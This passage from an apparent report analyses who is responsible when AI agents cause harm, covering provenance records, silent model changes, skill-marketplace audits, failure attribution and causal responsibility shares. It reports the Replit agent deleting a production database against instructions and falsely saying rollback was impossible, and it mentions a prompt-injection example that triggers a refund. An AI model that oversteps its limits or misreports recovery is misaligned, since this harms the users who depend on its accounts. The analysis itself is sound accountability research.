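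The agent could also reach the production database, which held the live data, while doing development work. A separate development database would have limited the damage even if the agent had ignored every instruction. Lemkin was able to recover the data, so one safeguard did exist, but Fortune (2025) reported that the agent had told him a rollback to an earlier state wouldn't work. A user in that position needs a source of information about recovery other than the agent that caused the loss.

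Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation, NDTV reported. Replit began separating development from production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode, in which users could discuss changes without risking live code. Tom's Hardware reported that the company also intended to enforce code freezes in future. By taking these steps, Replit accepted responsibility for the product's design, though a refund is not an admission of legal liability.

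Replit can't defend itself by saying that Lemkin approved the action, because he had refused permission in advance. It could better argue that he chose to let an experimental agent work with live data, and The Stack quoted him acknowledging that Replit was a tool "with flaws like every tool". That is a fair point about how cautious an agent owner should be. But Replit could separate the databases for all its customers at once, and it started doing so within two days of Lemkin's public complaint. There is therefore a strong case for holding Replit mainly responsible, even if Lemkin could have done more to protect himself.

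Zhong and colleagues propose YoloFS, a system that keeps all of an agent's file changes in a separate holding area, where they don't take effect until the user accepts them. The agent can't accept its own changes. Agents detected and reversed the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed in the holding area, where the user could still reject them. The method covers files but not messages to other companies, so the retailer could hold back a draft order but not one that had already reached the supplier.

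## The origin and versions of models and tools

A spending limit could have stopped the order for 500 boxes even if nobody knew why the price tool's output had changed. To explain the change, an investigator needs to know who supplied the tool, which version the retailer had tested and which version was in use on the day of the order.

### Bills of materials, registries and credentials

An AI bill of materials lists the models, data and software in a system, with their suppliers and versions. In the CSIRO architecture, one registry holds these lists for outside models, tools and agents. The agent's software searches a separate tool and agent registry when it needs help with a task. Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent could refuse to run anything of questionable origin. That works only if the software checks the bill of materials before it uses what it found in the tool and agent registry.

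A bill of materials can also include verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about a supplier or its product. For example, an auditor might certify that the price tool's provider announces changes 30 days ahead. The retailer can check the signature itself, but the credential covers only what the auditor examined at the time. A provider that stopped announcing changes in April could still present a valid credential from January.

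In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of what a bill of materials for AI should contain. Its fields cover the document itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The guidance distinguishes an entry's author from the component's producer. If the retailer writes and signs the entry for the price tool, the tool's provider has not vouched for its contents. An author who can't obtain a version number or a hash should write "unknown", so that readers can tell that the information was unavailable, not overlooked.

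The guidance is voluntary. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that 48 optional fields can't serve as a minimum, and that some, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They propose a shorter list and, in the meantime, contracts and regulations that require producers to know what is in their products.

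*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) argues that a list of an agent's components also needs an inventory of what the system is allowed to do. The G7 group considered a field for autonomy but left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through their own safety rules. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to what the retailer needs, because its proposed entry for a tool server includes the server's permissions and the date of its last audit.

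### An entry for the price tool

The sample entry below combines fields from these proposals with a saved test reply. The values are invented. The retailer tested the tool on 3 March, and its agent ordered the 500 boxes on 2 June.

| Field | At the test, 3 March | At the order, 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | The price tool's provider | The same |
| Author of the entry | The retailer | The retailer |
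| Version and release date | 2.3, 10 February | 2.4, 20 May |
| Provider's signature on the release record | Valid | Valid |
| Hash of the program | Unknown, because it runs on the provider's servers | Unknown |
| Hash of the tool's published description | 71c0… | 71c0… |
| Permissions | Read prices | Read prices |
| Reply for the same product | Price 4, unit 1 | Price 48, unit 12 |
| Retailer's last test | 3 March | 3 March |

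Three dated records show that the unit changed after the test. The saved reply from March shows a unit of 1 in version 2.3, the provider's signed release record dates version 2.4 to 20 May, and the agent's log for 2 June shows a unit of 12 in version 2.4. The provider therefore can't claim that the retailer tested the tool with boxes and overlooked them.

The retailer could prove less if the provider had changed its data and left the version at 2.3. The hash of the description wouldn't reveal the change, since the description stayed the same. The retailer would have only one reply from March and another from June, and the change could have happened at any time in the 91 days between them. If its software had asked for the price of the same product every morning, the retailer could date the change to within a day. The software could also have stopped purchasing until somebody looked into the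 change.

The entry also counts against the retailer, whose software let the agent use a 13-day-old version that nobody at the retailer had tested. A co-versioning registry could prevent this if it covered tools and instructions as well as models. The retailer tested a combination, such as one version of the model with price tool 2.3 and the seventh draft of the instructions. Switching to price tool 2.4 creates a new combination even if the model stays the same, and the software could hold back orders until someone had tested the new combination.

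### Models that change behind the same name

The name an owner uses to request a model is often an alias, a label that the provider can point to a newer model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of deepseek-chat, a name that DeepSeek kept while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases in 19 months. If the retailer's log recorded only an alias, nobody could tell from it which model had passed on the quantity of 500.

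Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model providers using their public documents and ordinary customer access. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list of the version behind each alias. Seven published safety measurements, but none of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the provider's safety report. Replicate, a company that hosts models, shows that a tested model can be linked to the one in use, because it identifies each version by a hash and keeps old versions available.

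Requesting a dated version is a sensible precaution but may not be enough. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that providers may change the software, the hardware or even the model behind a fixed version, for example to block a new way of evading its safeguards. The same OpenAI model can also behave differently depending on the host, because Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service lacks. Friedman and Leiserson would therefore record both the supplier of a model, here Microsoft, and its origin, here OpenAI.

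An owner can detect some hidden changes to a model without access to its internals. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first words are tied. With randomness at its lowest setting, most prompts produce the same first word every time, but a tied prompt can produce either word. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, making one word appear more often.

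Suppose the retailer sends five such prompts three times each. If the model hasn't changed, all three answers to one prompt will agree by chance with probability

2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4.

The chance of this happening for all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000, so agreement on all five would be strong evidence of a change.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. The services were cheap on average, so the rate of lasting changes may differ for the models behind most commercial agents. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 a year for each service.

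A broken tie shows that something changed, but not that the model had become less likely to ask about an unclear unit. To show that, the retailer needs a test of its own. Say it keeps 100 practice orders with unclear units, and the model asks the buyer about 80 of them in March but only 55 in June. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100) ≈ 0.064.

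The drop of 0.25 is almost four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 practice orders and the same rates (16 of 20 and 11 of 20), the drop would be less than two standard errors, and the model provider could reasonably attribute it to chance.

For each run, the retailer has to save the practice orders, the model's complete outputs, the settings, the date, the model name it requested and the name the service returned. It must also use the same instructions and tool replies both times, or the model provider can blame them for any difference in the results. The retailer should check that it is allowed to run such tests, because six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

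*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes "compatibility gates", which run tests of this kind automatically and block an update that falls below the owner's standards. A gate gives the retailer control when the retailer chooses when to switch versions. If the provider changes the model without changing its name, and no contract requires notice, the retailer finds out only at its next test.

### What skill marketplaces check

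An owner may know even less about what its agent gets from a marketplace. Many agents can install skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with programs, for a particular task. The agent follows the instructions using its own permissions. OpenClaw's public marketplace is called ClawHub. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying et al., 2026) reports that attackers used it to spread malicious skills by the hundred, which came to light in February 2026.

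Skill marketplaces differ in what they check. According to *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), ClawHub focuses on security and on whether a skill keeps to its purpose, while SkillHub also rates qualities such as practicality and maintainability. SkillsMP, which indexes over four million skill files, provides no evaluation data.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *SkillProbe* that over 90 per cent of popular skills on ClawHub failed their audit. They used language model agents to check the 2,500 most downloaded skills as of 16 March 2026 for malicious code, programs that didn't match their descriptions, and dangerous combinations.

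A skill "failed" here if the audit produced any finding at all. Only 247 skills, or 9.9 per cent, had none. The audit approved another 59.8 per cent with minor findings and marked the remaining 30.4 per cent "conditional", a verdict for low-risk discrepancies and findings that a person should review. It reported no outright rejections. Hu and colleagues repeat the 90 per cent figure without this definition, which makes popular skills sound far more dangerous than the audit found them to be.

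The result also depends on the auditor. When Guo and colleagues had eight models audit the same 20 skills, the share marked conditional ranged from 5 to 45 per cent. Yang and colleagues found a similar disagreement between two scanners that ClawHub uses. Tencent's scanner reported at least a low-risk finding for 55.2 per cent of skills. NVIDIA's did so for 91.4 per cent and recommended against installing 45.8 per cent.

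Very few of those skills are likely to be malicious. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16 per cent, but when they rechecked the 157, they agreed with that finding for only 95. The best detector in their own tests missed 7.0 per cent of malicious skills and flagged 6.3 per cent of harmless ones. If it scanned 100,000 skills, 160 of them malicious, it would flag about 149 malicious skills and 6,290 harmless ones, so only about 2 per cent of its warnings would be right. If ten times as many of the 100,000 were malicious, about four warnings in five would still be false.

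A retailer that installs a flagged skill is therefore not necessarily careless, and a clean scan doesn't prove that a skill is safe. It would be more useful to know whether anyone at the retailer read the finding and recorded a reason for installing the skill anyway. The marketplace should also explain its warnings, because flagging nearly half of its listings gives users little help in choosing.

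### What agent developers disclose

A retailer that buys a finished agent depends on what the developer chooses to disclose. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 items of information about each of 30 agents. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 items (17 per cent), including 135 of the 240 on safety (56 per cent). The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives the total number of missing items as 198, but the AI Agent Index website now gives 227.

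Business workflow agents, the kind a retailer would probably buy, did worse than average, with 66 per cent of their safety fields blank. Of all 30 agents, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, 23 had no information about outside testing, and only four had a safety report on the agent itself. A report on the underlying model is a poor substitute because it can't show how the model behaves with a particular set of tools and permissions.

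A blank field means the researchers found no public information by the end of 2025, but a developer may tell a paying customer more. The retailer should ask before it buys, while it can still choose another product.

### When there is no obvious supplier

Suppose the retailer installs two skills from different publishers. One reads supplier contracts to find agreed prices, and the other compares prices by sending them to an outside website. Each passes its audit, but together they send confidential contract prices to the website, against the retailer's rules. Hu and colleagues describe such a case, in which separately approved skills break regulations when an agent combines them. They conclude that nobody can be held accountable, because nobody set out each party's obligations in advance.

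The G7 guidance has a field for the producer of the whole system as well as for the producer of each model. The retailer created this system when it installed both skills and let them share data, so it should be listed as the supplier of the combination. If a platform provider had sold the skills as a bundle, that provider should be listed instead. If the agent's software had picked the second skill from a marketplace, the listed supplier should be whoever allowed the software to add skills without checking them against those already installed. Each publisher remains the supplier of its own skill, and the publisher of the second should be accountable for any failure to disclose that its skill sends data to a website.

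Owners can also check combinations of skills more easily than marketplaces can. Twenty installed skills form 190 pairs, whereas the 2,500 skills in the SkillProbe study form more than three million. Guo and colleagues reduce the work by labelling each skill's risky outputs and sensitive inputs and comparing the labels with nine attack patterns. They found at least one risk of this kind in 499 skills and drew 75,373 connections among them. A connection means only that two skills share a type of risk, not that an attack combining them would work.

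Responsibility for a tool is harder to assign when the agent writes the tool itself, as the CSIRO architecture allows. Suppose the price tool is offline, so the agent writes a short program to read prices from the supplier's website, and the program records the price of a box as the price of an item. No outside company offered this tool. The model generated the code, the platform provider's product allowed it to run, and the retailer left that feature on.

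The retailer is the strongest candidate for producer, because it let its agent run code that nobody had reviewed and use the result to spend money. The entry should list the model provider as the origin of the code. The error may have come from its model, but the company did not know what the program was for. If the platform provider switched the feature on by default and gave the retailer no way to see or disable it, the platform provider should be the producer instead.

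The entry has to exist before the program runs, since the agent may delete the program seconds later. Friedman and Leiserson warn that a bill of materials can't fully capture a system whose parts appear and disappear during a task. The retailer's software could still save the code, its hash, the request that led to it and the model's version, and refuse to run any program without such an entry. The entry should also list any public code libraries the program uses, because those do have outside suppliers. If the retailer later publishes the program on a marketplace, it becomes a tool provider to everyone who installs it.

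## Tracing a harm to its causes

The retailer can use its log, its grants and its list of components to reconstruct the order for 500 boxes and name the supplier of every part, but these records don't show how much each part mattered. The log shows that the price tool returned a unit of 12 and that the retailer had set no spending limit. To call either of these a cause, somebody has to work out what would have happened otherwise.

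### Why reading the log isn't enough

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund is the harmful step in the log, but it only carries out the decision made in the step before. Similarly, in the retailer's case, entry 6 records the €24,000 commitment, but the model had already passed on the quantity of 500 in entry 3.

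The earliest entry that looks odd may not be the cause either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether an event caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They cite an earlier study in which verification failures were also frequent in successful runs. Similarly, if the purchasing model marks units as unclear in hundreds of orders that turn out well, the same mark in the failed order explains little about the failure.

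### Counterfactual replay

An investigator can instead run an experiment by restoring the agent to an earlier point in the run, changing one thing, letting the agent continue and comparing the results. Shah's open-source tool lets the investigator make five kinds of change: have the model make a decision again, force a particular action, replace a tool's reply, edit the history that the model receives, or switch to another model from that point on.

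To replay the failed purchase, the investigator would start just before entry 3, with the recorded input, the same model version and the same settings. A stand-in would replace the supplier's ordering system so that the replay didn't place another real order for 6,000 items. The same input can produce different outputs, so a single replay is weak evidence. To take invented figures, suppose 90 of 100 unchanged replays end in the excess order, but only 10 of 100 do when the tool's reply is changed to give a price of €4 and a unit of 1. A real difference of that size would be strong evidence that the tool's reply affected the outcome.

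When an investigator asks the model to repeat a decision, everything after that decision happens again too. Repeating the price check also gives the model a new chance to handle the quantity properly, so the price check can appear to matter when it didn't. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new decision still makes a statistically clear difference, after which the outcome is settled. The method found the right step in an artificial three-step process whose cause Shah had built in. This test is necessary, but it is much easier than finding the cause in a real agent.

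Replay also depends on restoring the right starting point. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state several times and continued with fixed rules in place of a model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 states when the failure rate was 20 per cent. The saved states omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the software restored that position, all 24 matched the original run.

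The task's final result was the same in every case, so this fault might not have changed an investigator's conclusion. But it shows that agreement among replays is poor evidence that they match the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want every replay study to report how closely an unedited replay matches the original run, and they found no existing method that reports this. An exact match may be impossible with a hosted model, because its output can vary even at its least random setting. The study would then have to compare success rates over many runs.

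Editing the history can also create a situation that could never have occurred. If the investigator starts the replay after the order and changes the log to show 42 boxes, the log contradicts the supplier's system, which still shows 500. To avoid this, the replay has to begin before the event in question.

### How well models find the faulty step

Because replay requires a working copy of the agent and its surroundings, much of the research instead uses a language model to read the log and identify the mistake. The usual test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. For each run, human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. In the original tests, the best scores were 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step.

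Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply asked several recent models for the decisive step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a model first map which steps used information from which earlier steps. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of films at step 12, another agent overlooked one of those films at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. The map connected the three steps, and comparing the table with how it was later used identified step 16 as the decisive one. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate program on a language model's internal signals as it read 2,540 runs.

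| Method | Runs from Who&When | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best original scores, 2025 | Both kinds | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly (Zheng and colleagues) | Short, 9 steps on average | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Opus 4.8, asked directly (Zheng and colleagues) | Long, 29 steps on average | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 (Deng and colleagues) | Both kinds | 72.3% | 52.7% |
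| ReCast (Jin and colleagues) | Short | Not given | 45.4% |
| ReCast (Jin and colleagues) | Long | Not given | 33.3% |

These tests used different selections of runs, so small differences between the rows mean little. Even in the best result for all 184 runs, the step identified is wrong nearly half the time. That accuracy is good enough to show an engineer where to look first, but it would be weak evidence against a company that disputed the finding.

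Much higher scores have been reported on a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026), which contains 12,326 failed runs. Each was made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting one error, so the faulty step is known. ReCast identified that step in 91.4 per cent of its test runs after training on other runs from the same benchmark. But in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that injected errors can leave traces. A simple program that looked only at the words of each step in isolation found the error in all 311 runs from one of the benchmark's agent systems and in 95 per cent of 3,276 runs from another.

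In the system with 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored almost 100 per cent, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. Xu and Gao didn't test ReCast, so its score may reflect real skill. But the score might also depend on traces of the injection, and nobody injected an error into the retailer's purchase, so it is a poor guide to how well the method would do there.

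Better logs help more reliably. Who&When records each agent's output but not its input, and Chen, Wang and colleagues judged in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) that at least 21 per cent of its cases couldn't be settled from the outputs alone. On their own benchmark of 220 failures, adding the inputs and a description of the system raised accuracy in identifying the step responsible from about 17 to 30 per cent. Letting the investigating program rerun the agent raised it to 33 per cent. These results support recording the model's full input in entry 3, even though most of the steps named were still wrong.

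The decisive step is hard to identify partly because it depends on what one expects of each agent. If an agent invents a fact and a checking agent misses it, Chen and colleagues place the failure at the check, because checking was that agent's job and the run could still have been saved. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive step would be the invented fact, because it came first. Chen and colleagues' expert annotators, working independently, reached only moderate to substantial agreement on the step before they discussed the difficult cases.

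Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used replay to check labels that mark where a run first went wrong. They restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 failed runs, about 331 times per run, and measured how often it went on to succeed. Four recent models then marked the first mistake in each run. At 66 per cent of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success didn't fall. The models picked the step with the largest fall in only 7 of their 188 answers. The researchers also tested ten steps marked by a human annotator and found no fall at five of them.

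Some of those labels may still identify a real mistake, because Shen and colleagues compare each step with the agent's own usual behaviour. Suppose the purchasing model ignores unclear units so often that the excess order happens nine times in ten. The chance of a correct order is 0.1 before the model passes on the quantity and 0 afterwards. This drop is small, even if making the model ask the buyer would have raised the chance to 0.5. Shen and colleagues treat any task with a success rate of one in eight or less as having failed from the start, so their method would not locate a mistake in this purchase, even though the model's usual behaviour needs explaining.

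### From steps to companies

Even an accurate answer about steps might be of limited use to the retailer. In these benchmarks the "agent" is a piece of software, and the retailer owns both of the agents involved. Jin and colleagues also consider only the model's actions as possible causes, so a method like theirs could not identify the price tool's switch to boxes. It also could not identify the missing spending limit, because that isn't a step in the run.

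Hu and colleagues therefore apply the comparison to companies. They first list which company developed, deployed or maintained each component. For a company p, a harm ω and a run τ, they define its causal contribution as

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ].

The first term is the probability of the harm as things were. The second is its probability in a comparison run τ₋ₚ, in which the company still plays its role but its relevant decisions are removed or neutralised. Everything else stays the same as far as that makes sense. For the price tool's provider, the comparison run uses a price tool that behaves properly, since an agent with no price tool would be a different system.

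Causal contribution isn't enough for responsibility under their definition. The harm must also be one that the company should have foreseen. Each company's responsibility share, ρ, then has to meet three conditions:

1. It is proportional to κ if the company could have foreseen the harm, and zero if it couldn't.
2. All the companies' shares, plus a remainder ρ_inst for institutions, add up to 1.
3. No company that contributed to a foreseeable harm has a share of zero.

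The institutional remainder is the responsibility left over after the companies' shares. It falls on bodies that had the authority and the means to close the gap, for example through standards, certification or compensation schemes, but did not. One such body might be a regulator that knew price tools were being changed silently and had the power to require notice.

Hu and colleagues also want to divide responsibility by type. Their responsibility tensor is a three-way table, R[p, ω, d], with an entry for each company p, harm ω and dimension d. They discuss eight dimensions, including law, ethics, standards and professional practice. To get back to one share per company, they give each dimension a weight w and add up:

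ρ(p, ω) = Σ w_d × R[p, ω, d],

where the weights are positive and add up to 1.

### Dividing the €22,000

The probabilities in this example are invented. As things were, the probability of the excess order was 0.9. Without the tool's silent change, it would have been 0.1, because the model might still have made another mistake with the quantity. With a spending limit from the retailer, it would have been 0.3, because the sub-agent might have split the purchase into smaller orders. With a model that asks about unclear units, it would have been 0.5, because the buyer might have answered "500" without realising the question was about boxes.

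| Party | Probability after the change | κ | Payment if all could foresee the harm | Payment if the model provider couldn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool provider | 0.1 | 0.8 | €9,778 | €12,571 |
| Retailer | 0.3 | 0.6 | €7,333 | €9,429 |
| Model provider | 0.5 | 0.4 | €4,889 | €0 |

The three values of κ add up to 1.8. If there is no institutional remainder, the tool provider's share is 0.8/1.8, or four ninths of €22,000, and the other shares are calculated in the same way. If the model provider couldn't have foreseen the harm, its share is zero and the total falls to 1.4. The tool provider then bears 0.8/1.4 of the loss and the retailer 0.6/1.4.

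The retailer could estimate such probabilities by replay, though the estimates would be rough. With 100 runs for each condition, the standard error of the retailer's κ is

√(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100) ≈ 0.055.

A 95 per cent interval for that κ therefore runs from about 0.49 to 0.71. With the other two values held fixed, the retailer's part of the loss could range from about €6,400 to €8,200. More runs would narrow the range, but they wouldn't correct any error caused by the supplier's stand-in behaving differently from the real supplier.

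The choice of comparison can matter more than the number of runs. The table assumes that the tool provider should not have changed the units, but it may have been entitled to change them if it gave notice. Suppose notice would have reduced the probability only to 0.4, because the retailer might have overlooked it. The tool provider's κ is then 0.5, and the division becomes €7,333 for the tool provider, €8,800 for the retailer and €5,867 for the model provider. The retailer now pays the most, although the run is the same. Before a replay can measure the tool provider's contribution, somebody has to decide what its role required.

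The yes-or-no test for foreseeability creates another abrupt jump. An internal test report that moves the model provider from just below the threshold to just above it costs the company €4,889. Courts and contracts use many such thresholds, so this isn't a decisive objection, but a precise κ can make the result look more precise than the judgement about foreseeability it depends on.

### The remainder and duplicate causes

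The payments in the table assume an institutional remainder of zero, which the definitions don't require. The definitions fix the ratio between the companies' shares at 4:3:2 but leave the total open. A remainder of 0.1 would reduce the payments to €8,800, €6,600 and €4,400, with €2,200 left over. A remainder of 0.5, with €11,000 left over, would also satisfy the conditions, as would 0.99, because each company's share would still be above zero.

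Hu and colleagues define the remainder as 1 minus the companies' shares, so they can't use it to calculate those shares. They need a separate rule for the remainder's size. That size matters to the retailer, which has already paid the supplier and will be left with the remainder on top of its own share if no institution accepts it.

The same gap arises when the model provider couldn't foresee the harm. In the table, the other two companies cover the model provider's €4,889, but that amount could equally be added to the remainder. The tool provider would then still pay €9,778 and the retailer €7,333. Both solutions meet all three conditions.

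A worse problem arises when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose the agent consults two price tools from different companies, both of which switch to boxes without notice, and either switch alone is certain to produce the excess order. If one company had left its units alone, the other's change would still have caused the order, so the probability stays at 1 and κ is 1 − 1 = 0 for each company. Both shares are therefore zero, and the whole €22,000 goes to the remainder. The rule against zero shares doesn't help, because it applies only to companies whose κ is positive. Using the formula here amounts to accepting the excuse that Thompson rejected, that someone else would have done the same thing anyway.

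The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this. It imagines adding the faults one at a time, records how much each one raises the probability of harm when it is added, and averages over every possible order. With two price tools, A and B, there are two orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each company would bear €11,000. Shah uses the Shapley value for the opposite case, in which a failure occurs only when two faults are both present. Removing either fault prevents the harm, so each seems fully responsible and the contributions add up to 2. The Shapley value again assigns half to each. In an artificial test of this kind, Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps involved and about 0 for an irrelevant one. They add up to about 0.89, close to the correct total of 0.91. Hu's formula also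 handles this case correctly, because it gives equal shares when the values of κ are equal.

The half-and-half split depends on assumptions that a company could dispute. The calculation gives every order of the faults equal weight, so it doesn't matter which company changed its tool first. It gives equal shares to faults with equal effects, even if one company was reckless and the other made an honest mistake. It also divides the entire increase in risk among the listed faults, so institutions get no share unless their failures are listed too.

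The result also depends on what counts as a single participant, which can't be decided mathematically. Suppose there are three price tools, any one of which is enough to cause the order, and one company runs two of them. That company bears two thirds of the loss (€14,667) if each tool counts as a participant, but half (€11,000) if each company does.

For the original purchase, calculating the Shapley value takes more evidence than calculating κ. The three faults have eight possible combinations, and the four invented probabilities cover only the full set and the sets with one fault missing. Suppose also that the probability is 0.2 with only the tool's silent change, and 0 with no faults, with only the missing limit, or with only a model that doesn't ask. The values for the tool provider, the retailer and the model provider are then about 0.47, 0.27 and 0.17, which add up to 0.9 before rounding.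 They would pay €11,407, €6,519 and €4,074 respectively.

The tool provider pays €1,630 more than under κ because its change can do some damage even when the others act properly. κ doesn't include this effect because it is calculated by removing one fault at a time while the other two stay in place. The number of combinations doubles with each extra participant and reaches 1,024 with ten, so Shah estimates the values from a random sample of orderings.

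### What the experiment measured

Hu and colleagues offer what they call preliminary evidence that a causal signal can be estimated while an agent is running. They used runs from four benchmarks: WebArena (web browsing), TAU2Bench (customer service), SkillsBench (work with skills) and TerminalBench (command-line tasks). They trained monitoring programs to read a partial run and score the risk that it would soon fail. A partial run counted as about to fail if the full run did fail and fewer than a set number of steps remained.

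All the trained monitors ranked these partial runs much better than chance. The paper's own monitors, which combine neural networks with simpler symbolic states, also clearly beat a language model without special training. The retailer could run such a monitor alongside its spending limit to stop suspicious orders before the agent does damage.

But the experiment didn't estimate κ for any company. That would have required changing one company's decisions and running the agent again. The monitors only learned which patterns tend to come before a failure, and such a pattern can be a symptom rather than a cause. For example, one warning state in the browsing runs consisted of explicit error messages, such as "out of stock", which predict failure well but don't show who caused it.

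Hu and colleagues then interpret the warning states to decide which company is responsible. They attribute a search query that doesn't fit the task to the developer of a skill, for failing to specify the limits of retrieval. When the agent leaves for an outside search engine, they hold the platform operator responsible for not restricting navigation. These readings are possible, but the monitor's output contains nothing about either company's duties. A badly chosen query could also come from the model, and they assign no responsibility to its provider.

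A warning might not involve a fault. In one of the customer service states, the agent tells a customer that insurance isn't allowed after booking. If that is the company's policy, the agent has followed it.

### Cost and disputed weights

One of the two objections Hu and colleagues answer is that detailed records and checks cost money, slow down useful products and favour large companies. They reply that the real obstacle for agents is lack of trust. They cite research on self-driving cars as a parallel and argue that adoption depends more on public trust than on technical ability.

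The argument about trust may be right, but it doesn't answer the point about large companies. A small price-tool provider may have to pay for records and tests long before any extra trust brings it customers. Replaying a short purchase 400 times would probably be cheap for the retailer, but a realistic stand-in for the supplier's ordering system would cost more. Ten minutes of negotiation with the tool provider might settle a €22,000 dispute for less than either.

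The other objection is that companies and communities with different values will never agree on how much weight each dimension of responsibility deserves. Hu and colleagues accept this disagreement. They would let people responsible for each field set its weights openly, before anything goes wrong, so that others could see and challenge the choice.

An example with two dimensions and invented scores shows how much could depend on the weights.

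| Party | Law | Practice | Payment with equal weights | Payment with weights of 0.8 for law and 0.2 for practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool provider | 0.3 | 0.6 | €9,900 | €7,920 |
| Retailer | 0.5 | 0.2 | €7,700 | €9,680 |
| Model provider | 0.2 | 0.2 | €4,400 | €4,400 |

With equal weights, the tool provider's share is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45. If law is given more weight, the retailer pays the most. It is better to debate the weights openly before the loss than to hide the choice inside a calculation.

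However, the definitions don't allow both of these results. If all three companies could foresee the harm, their shares must be proportional to κ, which gives a ratio of 4:3:2. Neither set of payments in the table has that ratio. The scores and weights would have to be chosen to reproduce that ratio, in which case the weights couldn't change what anyone paid. If the weights are meant to settle disagreements about values, Hu and colleagues have to give up the rule that responsibility is proportional to causal contribution.

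## Arguments for where responsibility should fall

Hu and colleagues' formula can divide the retailer's €22,000 only after somebody decides what each company's role required. People defend such decisions on five main grounds: control over the action, ability to foresee the harm, the cost of preventing it, benefit from the activity, and promises made or accepted. In the purchase, these grounds don't all point to the same company.

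### Control and foresight

Under the argument from control, a party is responsible only for what it could have changed. An agent's owner can change what the agent is able to do by setting its permissions, so the owner is responsible for how the agent uses them. The retailer could have set a spending limit. The tool provider controlled the units in its replies but not anyone's orders.

However, nobody at the retailer chose the step that caused the damage. Reed and colleagues argue that autonomous AI can break the link between control and responsibility, because existing regulation assumes that people control the process. One reply is that control over the agent's limits is enough for responsibility, just as a person who leaves a gate open is responsible for the dog getting out, even without choosing which way it runs. This reply works well for spending, which the retailer could cap, but less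 well for the agent's failure to ask about units, because no permission setting makes a model notice that a unit is unclear.

Under the argument from foresight, a party is to blame for a harm if it could have expected harm of that kind and failed to take reasonable precautions. The retailer could have expected its agent to sometimes get a quantity wrong. The tool provider could have expected an unannounced change of units to cause someone to order the wrong amount. The model provider knew nothing about the retailer's stock, but it may have learned from its tests how often the model acts on unclear quantities.

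Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who proposes that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the AI is explainable. If so, everyone involved could use a model's opacity as an excuse, and a company could improve its legal position by learning less about its own product. The usual reply is that a company needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. But the kind of harm can be defined too broadly, since anyone can foresee that an agent might do something harmful. "The agent may order the wrong quantity" is specific enough to be useful because it suggests limiting the order total as a precaution.

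Reed and colleagues cite Fraser and Suzor, who argue that the responsible party must have knowledge and control at the same time. In the purchase, the model provider may know about the weakness but can't stop the order, and the retailer, which can stop it, may not know about the weakness. If the test requires detailed knowledge of the fault, neither company meets it.

### Cost of prevention and benefit

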